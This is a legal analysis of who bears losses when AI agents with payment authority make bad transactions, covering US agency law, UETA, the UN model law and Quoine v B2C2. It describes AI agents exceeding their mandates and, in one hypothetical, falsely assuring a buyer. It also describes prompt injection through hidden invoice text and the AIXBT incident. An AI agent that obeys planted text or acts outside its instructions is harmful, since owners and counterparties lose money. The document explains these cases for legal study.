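# Who is liable when an AI agent with signing authority makes a bad transaction

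## Signing authority, the parties, and the order of questions

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and carries out tasks by itself. Financial firms first used language models mostly as assistants that drafted text or code and left the final action to an employee, according to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market survey from the US non-profit FinRegLab. An AI agent can also take the final action, such as paying an invoice, buying a plane ticket or selling shares, without anyone reviewing the transaction first.

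Such products are now on general sale. In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could let AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases for them (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). By October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected to double that number within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026).

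When one of these transactions goes wrong, the loss has to fall on a person or a company, because a court cannot order the software to pay. There are usually several candidates.

### How an AI agent signs

Signing a transaction means supplying whatever the payment system requires before it will carry it out. AI agents vary a good deal in what they hold for this purpose and in how much damage they can do.

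A crypto wallet signs transfers with a private key, a long secret number. The blockchain network checks that a transfer carries a valid signature from that key and that the wallet holds enough money. It does not check who was running the software or what the owner wanted. An AI agent that holds the key itself can therefore empty the wallet. Some wallet companies keep the key out of the agent's reach. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* keep the private key in Coinbase's infrastructure, never expose it to the language model, and cap the agent's spending per session and per transaction. Circle splits the key into two shares, requires both for a signature, and exposes neither to the agent. The user sets the spending policy.

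A session key is a narrower grant. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for wallets on the Ethereum blockchain, describes how an application can obtain one. The application requests a permission from the wallet, such as an allowance of a set size that expires on a set date. The wallet displays the request, and the user approves or rejects it. If the user approves, a separate session account can use the permission, even while the user is offline, until it expires or the user revokes it. In an example from MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, an application may spend 10 USDC (a token that tracks the US dollar) each day for a month. In MetaMask's version, the session account holds no tokens, only the permission to act on the user's account. All this depends on the wallet's code. The draft standard requires wallets to enforce permissions correctly but does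 not specify how.

Card networks issue tokens, which stand in for the real card number. Fourez and Haymond (2025), who work for Mastercard, describe the company's tokens for AI agents in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*. The cardholder sets permissions and limits, and each payment is linked to an identified agent. Mastercard is also working on a standard record of what the shopper approved. Robinhood (2026) gives the AI agent its own virtual card with a spending limit and lets the customer choose whether to approve each purchase.

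The crudest method is to give the agent the customer's bank login. Software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and password looks to the bank like the customer. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had built working AI agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Ward expects consumers' agents to need limits set by the bank, like the restricted and logged payment authority that corporate treasury systems already give software.

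Finally, an AI agent may have the right to place orders on a trading platform. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can place trades in only one. It trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

### The power to sign and the right to sign

The last few paragraphs describe signing authority, which is the technical power to make a transaction take effect. The legal right to make the transaction is separate. It depends on what the owner of the money agreed to, which no network checks.

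Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, said on a panel covered by American Banker that a bank has to confirm four things: that it has the right human, that the right AI agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission to act, and that the customer intended the agent to do what it did. A correct password or a valid signature is some evidence that the human and the agent are the right ones, but it is poor evidence of permission and almost no evidence of the customer's intention.

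The mandate is the set of instructions and limits that define what the AI agent may do with its signing authority. The wallet or card software may enforce part of it, such as a $50,000 cap that blocks a $60,000 payment. The rest often exists only as words in the agent's instructions, such as "buy nothing speculative". If the agent misreads or ignores those words, its signature is still valid. Most of the hard cases come from these unenforced instructions, because the payment system has followed its rules and the owner has still lost money on something nobody allowed.

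### The parties

Five parties can have a stake in the transaction.

- The owner is the person, or the group of people, to whom the money legally belongs.
- The operator sets the AI agent to work and gives it the means to sign.
- The developer makes the model or the agent software. These may be two different companies, and Quick and colleagues note that the division of liability between them is unclear.
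- The wallet or payment provider holds the key, runs the account or issues the card. It can often block a transaction that the AI agent has requested.
- The counterparty is on the other side of the transaction. It may be a supplier, an investor or a thief.

One person can have more than one of these roles. A Robinhood customer who connects an AI agent is normally both owner and operator, the company behind the agent is the developer, and Robinhood is the provider. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears all the risk of the agent's orders, and Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

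The word "agent" can be confusing here because in law it means a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A legal agent can own property and be sued for exceeding its instructions. An AI agent can do neither, so rules written for legal agents need some adjustment before they can apply to it.

People often say that an AI agent "does not own the funds" it moves, which can mean two things. The first is that an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability under current US law, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. This is true of every AI agent, so someone else must pay. The second is that the money may not be the operator's either, and may belong to clients, investors or the members of a fund. If it is lost, these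 people did not choose the AI agent and may never have seen its mandate. They may have a claim against the operator who chose it, whereas a person who loses their own money through their own AI agent has no separate operator to sue.

### Two recorded losses

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde with a Twitter account and a crypto wallet holding $50,000. Strangers created a token in its name and gave it 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. It began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who begged from it online. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traced the loss of its tokens to a software crash. He had to start a new session, in which the agent could read the logs of its earlier gifts but had no record of the 52 million tokens. A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat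 an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it. Pash found no sign of an attack.

The reported size of the loss varies. Pash put it at about $450,000, as did Godbole (2026) in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, and the OECD's incident entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), gives $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, valued the tokens at roughly $250,000 at the time of the transfer, and ForkLog gave the same value. The higher figures probably reflect a later price, since Pash wrote that within an hour the token's total market value had risen above its level before the mistake. Anyone claiming for a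 loss like this would have to argue about the valuation date.

Accounts of the mandate also differ. Pash wrote that he told the AI agent to be itself and have fun. ForkLog reported that he told it to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. Giving away the entire holding is plainly outside the second instruction but only arguably outside the first.

The other loss involved an intruder. On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, sent away 55.5 ETH, the currency of Ethereum. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values this at about $106,200 and says an attacker reportedly got into the bot's dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts. The Block's news report, *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), and the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) both give about 55 ETH and $100,000. The figures differ only by rounding and exchange rate.

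The attacker's method is less certain. The bot's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, blamed unauthorized access to the dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The Block suggested that social media posts might also have led it to pay. That would be prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that an AI agent reads and follows as an instruction. The distinction could matter in court, because a break-in raises the question of who should have secured the controls, while prompt injection raises the question of whether anyone should have given signing authority to software that strangers could steer by writing to it.

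### A fund with 400 members

Neither incident involved an operator who clearly held other people's money, so an invented case is more useful for working through the law. A firm with $100,000 of its own assets runs a $2,000,000 fund that belongs to 400 members, whose average stake is $5,000. The firm's AI agent may sign transfers of up to $50,000 without approval. There are five versions of the case, each starting with the full $2,000,000, and a different thing goes wrong in each.

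| | What happens | Loss | Who is out of pocket first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The AI agent pays a $4,800 invoice as $48,000 | $43,200 | The members |
| (b) | Under instructions to hold only cash-like tokens, it buys $40,000 of a speculative token, which falls to $10,000 | $30,000 | The members |
| (c) | Hidden text in an invoice makes it send $50,000 to a thief | $50,000 | The members |
| (d) | It makes forty permitted trades of $50,000 each, which lose 25% | $500,000 | The members |
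| (e) | It falsely tells a buyer that a token is redeemable at par, meaning at full face value | $30,000 | The buyer |

The $50,000 cap prevents none of these. In (d) the AI agent never exceeds it, but the cap doesn't limit the total, and forty trades of $50,000 add up to $2,000,000, the whole fund.

The firm's assets matter as much as its legal position. With $100,000, it could cover the loss in (a), (b) or (c), but not all three, which total $123,200. In (d) it could cover at most a fifth of the loss, so a member with an average stake would lose $1,250 and recover no more than $250 from the firm, however strong the claim.

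### The order of questions

Quick and colleagues conclude that responsibility for a faulty transaction may depend on the means of payment, which business supplied the AI agent, and what went wrong and why. These facts matter at different stages of a case. It helps to take the legal questions in sequence because each answer changes how much loss is left to allocate.

1. Does the transaction bind the owner? If the purchase in (b) does not bind the members, they may have a claim to the $40,000 itself, and the fall in the token's price becomes somebody else's problem.
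2. Can anyone undo it? A supplier who returns the extra $43,200 in (a) ends the matter, apart from costs. The thief in (c) will not be so obliging.
3. Must a bank or card issuer refund it? This turns on how the money moved. A transfer straight from a crypto wallet may have no bank in it at all.
4. What does the operator owe the owner? Whatever loss remains now lies between the firm and its members. The trades in (d) are the difficult case, since the AI agent stayed within every limit and simply lost money.
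5. What does anyone owe to outsiders? The buyer in (e) has no stake in the fund and never agreed to deal with an AI agent on the firm's terms. The buyer may have a claim against the firm, the fund or both.
6. Who else has to contribute? The developer, the wallet provider and any insurer come last, because the size of a claim against them depends on what the firm or the members have had to bear. In (d), where the firm can pay only a fifth, this may be the question that the members care about most.

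## Deciding whether the transaction binds the owner of the money

An AI agent's transaction binds the owner of the money only if the law links the software to its operator and the operator to the owner. The first link is attribution, which treats the software's act as the act of the person who used it. The second is authority, which lets an operator who manages other people's money commit it only as far as the owners allowed or appeared to allow. When the operator is also the owner, as with most Robinhood customers, attribution usually settles the question.

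### Attribution under US law

The main US rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model state law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and New York has its own statute on electronic records and signatures.

Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review or action by an individual. An AI agent that runs unsupervised fits this definition. If a customer approves each purchase, the approval is the customer's own act, which leaves few of the agent's actions to attribute to the customer.

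Section 14 addresses the objection that nobody at the firm knew about the transaction. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what terms resulted, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The Massachusetts Legislature enacted the rule in almost the same words in *Automated transactions; contracts*. The commissioners explained in their comment on Section 14 that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A firm that starts an AI agent and gives it a wallet has therefore supplied the intention for the agent's later purchases, including ones the firm would have refused to make.

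Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The comment extends this to acts of the person's electronic agents, to prevent anyone from attributing a signature to the machine. One of the commissioners' examples is a computer that sends a purchase order in its user's name when inventory data meets preset conditions. Any kind of evidence can prove attribution. The commissioners mention public and private key pairs, which crypto wallets use to sign, and they accept that evidence of forgery can rebut the inference of attribution. The effect of an attributed signature depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law, so a firm may have made a purchase through its software and still have a defence such as mistake.

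Congress added a federal rule in section 101(h) of the E-SIGN Act of 2000, now in the U.S. Code (2010). A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, so long as their action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The federal rule therefore does not itself make anyone responsible for a program, and a court still has to find the attribution rule in state law. Both statutes also exclude most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state legislation that governs many bank payments, so they give a court more guidance on the purchase of a plane ticket than on the bank transfer that pays for it.

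All of this law is older than language models. The commissioners assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. They expected that artificial intelligence might change this, and wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats UETA as applying to AI agents built on language models, including when they make errors. That seems the better reading, since the definition depends on the absence of human review and does not require the program to be predictable.

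### The UN model law and unexpected actions

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which deals directly with unpredictable software. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators.

Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, for example by accepting the rules of a trading platform. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat attribution.

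When a firm runs an AI agent on another company's platform, it may be unclear who "used" the system. The guide points courts to the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the fund example, that person is the firm, which chose the AI agent and wrote its instructions. The guide also treats attribution separately from liability and agency law, because the person using the system may be acting for someone else.

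Article 8 lets a party disown an action by its own system if the party could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the party did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise, and a country can enact the rest of the model law without this article.

The condition about the other side's knowledge protects honest counterparties. A supplier who receives $48,000 on its own invoice for $4,800 should realise that something has gone wrong, whereas a seller who gets the market price for a token has no reason to. The condition about reasonable expectation is harder to apply to language models. Operators know that these models sometimes misread instructions, so a counterparty could argue that every mistake was foreseeable. Article 8 would then have very little effect on the AI systems that UNCITRAL mainly had in mind. A court can avoid this result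 by considering the particular action, as the guide directs, because a firm may expect occasional errors without expecting a tenfold overpayment.

Businesses can also settle the matter by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for this purpose, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

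### Authority to commit the owner's money

Attribution makes the firm responsible for the AI agent's purchase as the firm's own act. Whether the purchase also binds the members of the fund depends on agency law. The standard US summary of this law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often follow although it is not legislation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out most of the relevant rules. Under section 1.01, the principal and the legal agent must both agree to the relationship, and the principal must have control over the agent.

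Someone who only provides money may not be a principal, because a principal must have the right to control the agent. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, a Duke University law professor who was the Restatement's principal drafter, describes a case in which a sponsor gave a website operator $8,000. The sponsor was not the operator's principal because it had no right to control what the operator published.

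Members of a fund may have no right of control either. If the fund is a company or a partnership, that entity will often be the principal. The law professor Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that even a company's directors are not true agents of its shareholders under the Restatement. For simplicity, we assume in this example that the members' agreement makes the firm their legal agent, with power to invest the fund and pay its bills.

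The firm's acts can then bind the members in any of these ways:

- Actual authority (section 2.01) exists if the firm reasonably believes, when it acts, that the members want it to act that way. The belief must rest on what the members have communicated to the firm.
- Apparent authority (section 2.03) exists if the counterparty reasonably believes that the firm has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the members said or did.
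- Estoppel (section 2.05) can apply even if the members never presented the firm as their legal agent. It protects a counterparty who justifiably changed position, to its own cost, because it believed that the deal was for the members. The members must have caused that belief deliberately or carelessly, or known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it.
- Ratification (section 4.01) is approval after the event. It gives an unauthorised act the same effect as if the firm had had actual authority from the start.

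According to DeMott, details vary between common-law countries, but the basic doctrines are similar. The analysis would therefore begin much the same way in England or Singapore.

### Why secret limits rarely help the owner

Apparent authority depends on what the counterparty could see, so a limit that only the principal and the legal agent know about does not reduce it. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, an American case from 1917, Edison's company hired singers to perform live beside its recordings so that audiences could compare the two. It told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. The agent promised them unconditional pay, which was normal for recitals, and the singers knew nothing of the restriction. The court held the company to the promise.

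A principal is bound even when the agent disobeyed because the principal chose the agent and could have told the singers about the limit, while the singers had no practical way to discover it. DeMott adds that a legal agent may have had actual authority that the counterparty can't prove, and a principal who regrets the deal may falsely deny that authority. An operator who holds the only copy of an AI agent's instructions could do the same.

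The counterparty's belief that the agent has authority must be reasonable, and it must come from the principal's conduct. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), Albert Arillotta bought scrap railcars by e-mail, using an address with Recovery Express's domain name. He took the cars away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address and let him share its office, and lost. The court reasoned that a company e-mail address shows some association with the company, but that if it conferred authority to make contracts, a night watchman could bind the company to the same deals as its president.

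The counterparty may also not know that the members exist, which is common in crypto markets, where a seller sees only a wallet address. The law then calls the members undisclosed principals. Under section 2.06(2), they cannot rely on private instructions that give the firm less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected it to have if the outsider had known the members existed.

Withdrawing authority privately has limited effect too. Under section 3.11, apparent authority continues after actual authority ends, until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If the members dismiss the firm but tell nobody and let it keep the wallet key, its later dealings with regular suppliers may still bind the members.

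### What a valid signature shows

A valid cryptographic signature is good evidence for attributing a transaction but poor evidence that the agent had authority to make it, because the counterparty cannot tell from the signature whose money is in the wallet or what the mandate allows.

The signature is still stronger evidence of authority than Arillotta's e-mail address. A company gives e-mail addresses to almost everyone who works there, but it gives wallet keys only to people or programs that are meant to move money. A supplier who receives an ordinary payment from a wallet that has paid it before can reasonably assume that the payment is authorized. That assumption becomes less reasonable as the transaction becomes more unusual, and it is least reasonable when the counterparty wants more than the payment itself, such as a promise to buy something every month for three years.

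Limits that the counterparty can see help the owner. Mastercard's planned record of what the shopper approved could show a merchant that a purchase was outside the mandate, and a merchant who had read it could hardly claim to have relied on appearances. A spending cap in the wallet is more ambiguous, because a seller who knows that the fund's wallet blocks transfers above $50,000 may infer that a $40,000 transfer has passed all the relevant checks. That inference would be understandable but wrong in failure (b), where the limit to cash-like tokens was stated in words but not enforced by the wallet.

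### Approving a transaction afterwards

The members may want to keep a purchase that the firm had no authority to make. They would probably approve the purchase of the speculative token in (b) if its value had risen from $40,000 to $60,000, but they would not if it had fallen to $10,000. DeMott, in *Ratification*, compares the right to ratify to an option, since the principal can wait to see how the market moves and the counterparty, which thinks it already has a deal, cannot. This is one reason the law has to limit ratification.

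A knowledge requirement also limits ratification and protects the members. Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a person who did not know the material facts and did not realise that anything was missing. *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" and full knowledge of the relevant events. In DeMott's somewhat broader view of approval, a principal who knows the facts may ratify by keeping the benefit of the deal, or by staying silent if past dealings would lead the counterparty to take silence as agreement.

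Members who accept compensation do not necessarily ratify the transaction. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that accepting this payment ratified the settlement. The Colorado appeals court refused to find ratification without further investigation of the facts, because nothing in the papers the client signed said that taking the money would ratify the settlement. By the same reasoning, members who accept a payment from the firm or its insurer after (b) have probably not ratified the purchase, unless the settlement says that they do.

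Ratification also requires that somebody did the act, or claimed to do it, as the principal's legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case in which the plaintiff claimed that five businesses had ratified an unlawful text message. The court held that they could not have done so because the sender was not their agent. This requirement does not prevent the members from ratifying an AI agent's purchase, even if software cannot be a legal agent, because they would be ratifying an act of the firm, which used the software. The firm has nothing to ratify, since UETA already treats the purchase as its own act.

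### Whether an AI agent can exceed its authority

So far the only legal agent discussed has been the firm. It is disputed whether the AI agent should also count as one, or whether courts should at least treat it as one.

The Restatement (section 1.04, comment e) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. DeMott explains that only a person can be a principal or a legal agent, and a program is not a person because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. For this purpose it is like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was on a "frolic", meaning that he was acting for his own purposes, but this exception does not cover a malfunctioning program. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook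 on agency and business organisations, also states that machines and programs cannot be legal agents, and UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own.

A breach of instructions may therefore be no defence for the operator. A legal agent who buys the wrong thing has exceeded its authority, and the principal can then dispute the contract. The operator of a tool can't dispute it on that ground, because a tool has no authority to exceed. If the AI agent in (b) buys a speculative token after the firm told it to hold only cash-like ones, the purchase is still the firm's, though the instructions may help the firm to prove a mistake or show who was careless.

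Unlike a typewriter, an AI agent can misunderstand an instruction. Kolt argues that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors", because they plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which platforms are allowed, whether the agent must report back, or whether it may delegate. People leave similar gaps when they instruct human agents, and courts have used agency law to fill them for centuries.

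In (b), Kolt's approach is most useful for analyzing the relationship between the firm and its software. It highlights the discretion that the phrase "cash-like" left to the AI agent and how little the firm could know about the agent's abilities before relying on it. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies for a disloyal or careless agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on software that acts quickly and makes decisions people cannot interpret. But his observation that AI agents are actors does not settle whether the seller can keep the $40,000. DeMott's argument rests on legal capacity, and a program does not gain legal capacity by planning well.

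Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare agency law with computer science, since both deal with instructions that leave things out. In law, implied authority fills the gaps with what the principal would reasonably want. Computer scientists call their version value alignment. Both lead to the same answer in (b), because someone who asks for cash-like tokens does not want a speculative one, even if they gave no list of forbidden tokens. Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties. The seller in (b) is a third party. If an AI agent told sellers about its limits before buying, most disputes over apparent authority would disappear, because no seller could then reasonably rely on appearances.

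In later work, Desai and Riedl favour technical constraints over rules modelled on human agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. A wallet that could buy only tokens on an approved list would have prevented (b). Using such constraints is good advice for the firm, but it does not settle who bears the loss when the firm has not used them.

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White go further in their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. They argue that the law could treat a program as a legal agent for making contracts without recognising it as a person. The program's authority would come from the operator, and courts would then have a principled way to decide which contracts should bind the operator. Existing law offers some support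 for this, because a minor can make a contract for a principal that the minor could not make alone, so a legal agent does not need full legal capacity. But a minor, unlike a program, is a person who can hold some rights and agree to act for somebody else.

In (b), Chopra and White's approach would let the firm argue that the AI agent had no authority to buy the token, an argument it lacks under the Restatement. The seller would then have to rely on apparent authority. If that failed, the seller would normally have a claim against the legal agent, because a person who acts without authority is usually liable to the counterparty. DeMott calls this liability one of the foundational doctrines in cases of unauthorised agency. But such a claim is worthless against an AI agent, so an honest seller could lose the deal and have nobody to sue, while the firm that chose the AI agent and wrote its instructions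 paid nothing. This seems to me the most serious objection to the approach.

Agency law assumes that a legal agent acts under its principal's control, but the company that trained the model also shapes what an AI agent does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that these background parties undermine the goals of current agency law, and that the law should adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them. In (b), the firm might say that the developer's training, not the firm's instructions, led to the purchase. This argument may have merit as a reason for the firm to recover money from the developer, but it is a weak answer to the seller, who had no more control over the training than the firm did and had no part in choosing the AI agent.

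Treating the AI agent as the firm's subagent would also create a delegation problem. Under section 3.15, a legal agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Members whose agreement did not allow delegation could therefore challenge every transaction the AI agent made, including the successful ones. A firm needs no such permission to use a tool, although the members' agreement may restrict which tools it uses.

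For these reasons, the Restatement's position is the safer guide to what a US court would do today, but it concerns only the relationship between the operator and its software. The firm is a legal agent in the ordinary sense, so the members can still argue that the firm exceeded its authority, whatever the status of the AI agent.

### Failures (a), (b) and (c)

The table gives the likely results on both views. It assumes that the members' agreement, like the AI agent's instructions, allows only cash-like tokens. Failure (b) has two rows because the result can depend on how the AI agent bought the token.

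| | If the AI agent is a tool | If courts treat it as a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Overpaid invoice | The members owe $4,800. The other $43,200 is the firm's mistaken payment. | The members owe $4,800. Nobody had real or apparent authority to pay the rest. |
| (b) Token bought on an open exchange | Probably binds the firm and the members | Probably binds the firm and the members |
| (b) Token bought from a seller who relied on the AI agent's assurances | Binds the firm, but probably not the members | Probably binds neither |
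| (c) Payment to a thief | The firm's act, but the thief has no right to the money | Unauthorised, and the thief has no right to the money |

In (a), the firm had authority to pay the invoice, and the supplier was entitled to $4,800. No reasonable supplier would think the members had agreed to pay ten times the price, so apparent authority does not cover the excess. Article 8 of the UN model law would probably give the same result in countries that have enacted it. The AI agent's status makes no practical difference, and the remaining task is to recover the extra $43,200.

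Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million tokens is similar in that the stranger who received it could not reasonably have believed that Pash meant to give him the whole holding, since he had asked for only about $320. Pash's loose instructions matter less here than they first appear to, because the AI agent had permission to have fun but had only tried to make a small gift.

On an open exchange, the seller in (b) probably knew nothing about the fund. If so, the members are undisclosed principals, and they cannot rely on a private limit that an outsider would not expect. Managers of crypto funds regularly buy speculative tokens, so a $40,000 purchase would not look unusual. If courts treated the AI agent as a legal agent, the same rule would prevent the firm from relying on its private instructions to the software. Either way, the purchase stands, and the members bear the $30,000 loss unless the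 firm must compensate them for breaching its duties.

The two views give different answers if the AI agent negotiated privately with the seller and said that the fund was allowed to hold the token. Apparent authority must be traceable to the principal, so a legal agent cannot create it just by claiming to have it. If the AI agent is a tool, its assurance is the firm's own statement, and the seller can hold the firm to it. The seller cannot hold the members to it, because the firm is their legal agent and was only claiming authority for itself. If the AI agent is a legal agent, its assurance does not bind the firm either. The seller then needs other conduct by the firm that suggested authority, and a funded wallet may or may not be enough. If the sale fails, the seller has to return $40,000 and take back a token worth $10,000.

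The result in (b) could change if the members' agreement allowed the firm to buy any token and only the AI agent's instructions were narrower. On the Restatement's view, the firm would then have made a purchase of a kind that the members permitted, which suggests that it had actual authority. But actual authority depends on what the legal agent, here the firm, reasonably believed when it acted, and nobody at the firm had any belief about this purchase. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's programming and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges. A judge who took that approach might infer from the instructions that the firm did not want the token. Even then, the members would have trouble escaping the purchase, because the seller could rely on appearances.

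In (c), hidden text in an invoice led the AI agent to send $50,000 to a thief. Even if the thief wrote the text, a court would probably attribute the transfer to the firm, because the firm had set the AI agent to read and pay invoices and the agent signed with the firm's key. Article 7 of the UN model law leaves some room for argument, since the firm deployed and controlled the system but only the thief benefited. The AIXBT loss is harder to attribute to the bot's owner if an intruder did queue the prompts through the bot's dashboard, because the intruder was then arguably the person using the system for that purpose.

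Attribution does not help the thief, who knew that nobody had authorised the payment and gave nothing in return. It would matter if the hidden text had made the AI agent buy $50,000 of equipment from an honest shop for delivery to the thief. The shop would have a signed order, full payment and no reason to suspect anything. If the AI agent is a tool, the order counts as the firm's own. If it is a legal agent, the shop has a good case for apparent authority, provided that funds like this one ordinarily buy such equipment. The shop could then probably keep the $50,000, and the members would have to seek it from the firm or the thief.

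## Deciding whether the transaction can be undone

An owner can sometimes reverse a binding transaction, depending largely on whether the recipient has a contract that entitles them to the money. If the AI agent agreed to a terrible price, the owner has to challenge the contract itself. If the agent paid ten times the agreed price, the owner can accept the contract and ask for the excess back, which is much easier.

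### Contracts made by mistake

Courts do not normally release people from contracts that turn out badly. Unilateral mistake is a narrow exception that applies when only one side was mistaken and the other knew, or should have known, of the mistake. The leading decision on how it applies to software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of its market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new offers, and the existing ones ran down over the next six days. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ETH from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated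 that their collateral no longer covered their loans and automatically bought ETH for them at the best available price.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, a director, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin (BTC) per ETH so the software could keep running if those orders disappeared. The market rate was about 0.04 BTC. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ETH for about 3,093 BTC, roughly 250 times the market price.

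Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described filled orders as irreversible, but Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had never meant to pay such a price.

B2C2 won by four judges to one. The majority found no mistake about the terms of the trades, because both sides' programs had worked as intended. The customers' only mistake was assuming that the exchange would not break down.

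The majority also considered what would happen if the mistake had been of the right kind. In Singapore, a contract is void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If that party merely should have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if the party also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. They chose the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was complete. The question was whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

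The evidence favoured Boonen. He had included the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had lowered it twice. To foresee these trades, he would have had to predict the whole chain of events that began with Quoine's passwords.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have set the trades aside. He thought a court should consider what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded, even if no human was watching. That was easy to answer here because Boonen had e-mailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the e-mail little weight, since it showed only what Boonen thought after the trades. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not accept that traders had agreed to whatever the machines did after an obvious malfunction. He would not,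 however, have reversed the trades at the expense of an honest third party who had since bought the bitcoin.

### Whether the test can work for language models

The majority developed its test for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to different payments on different days. Switching off the randomness would not solve the legal problem. The majority could examine Boonen's state of mind because he had chosen the 10 BTC price himself, but nobody chooses the individual prices a language model offers or accepts.

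The test is fairly easy to apply if the AI agent belongs to the side that loses money. If the firm's AI agent offers a human dealer $48,000 for equipment with a list price of $4,800, a court can examine what the dealer knew in the ordinary way. The firm may even have a better case than Quoine's customers did, because its software did not work as intended and it can argue that there was a mistake about the price itself.

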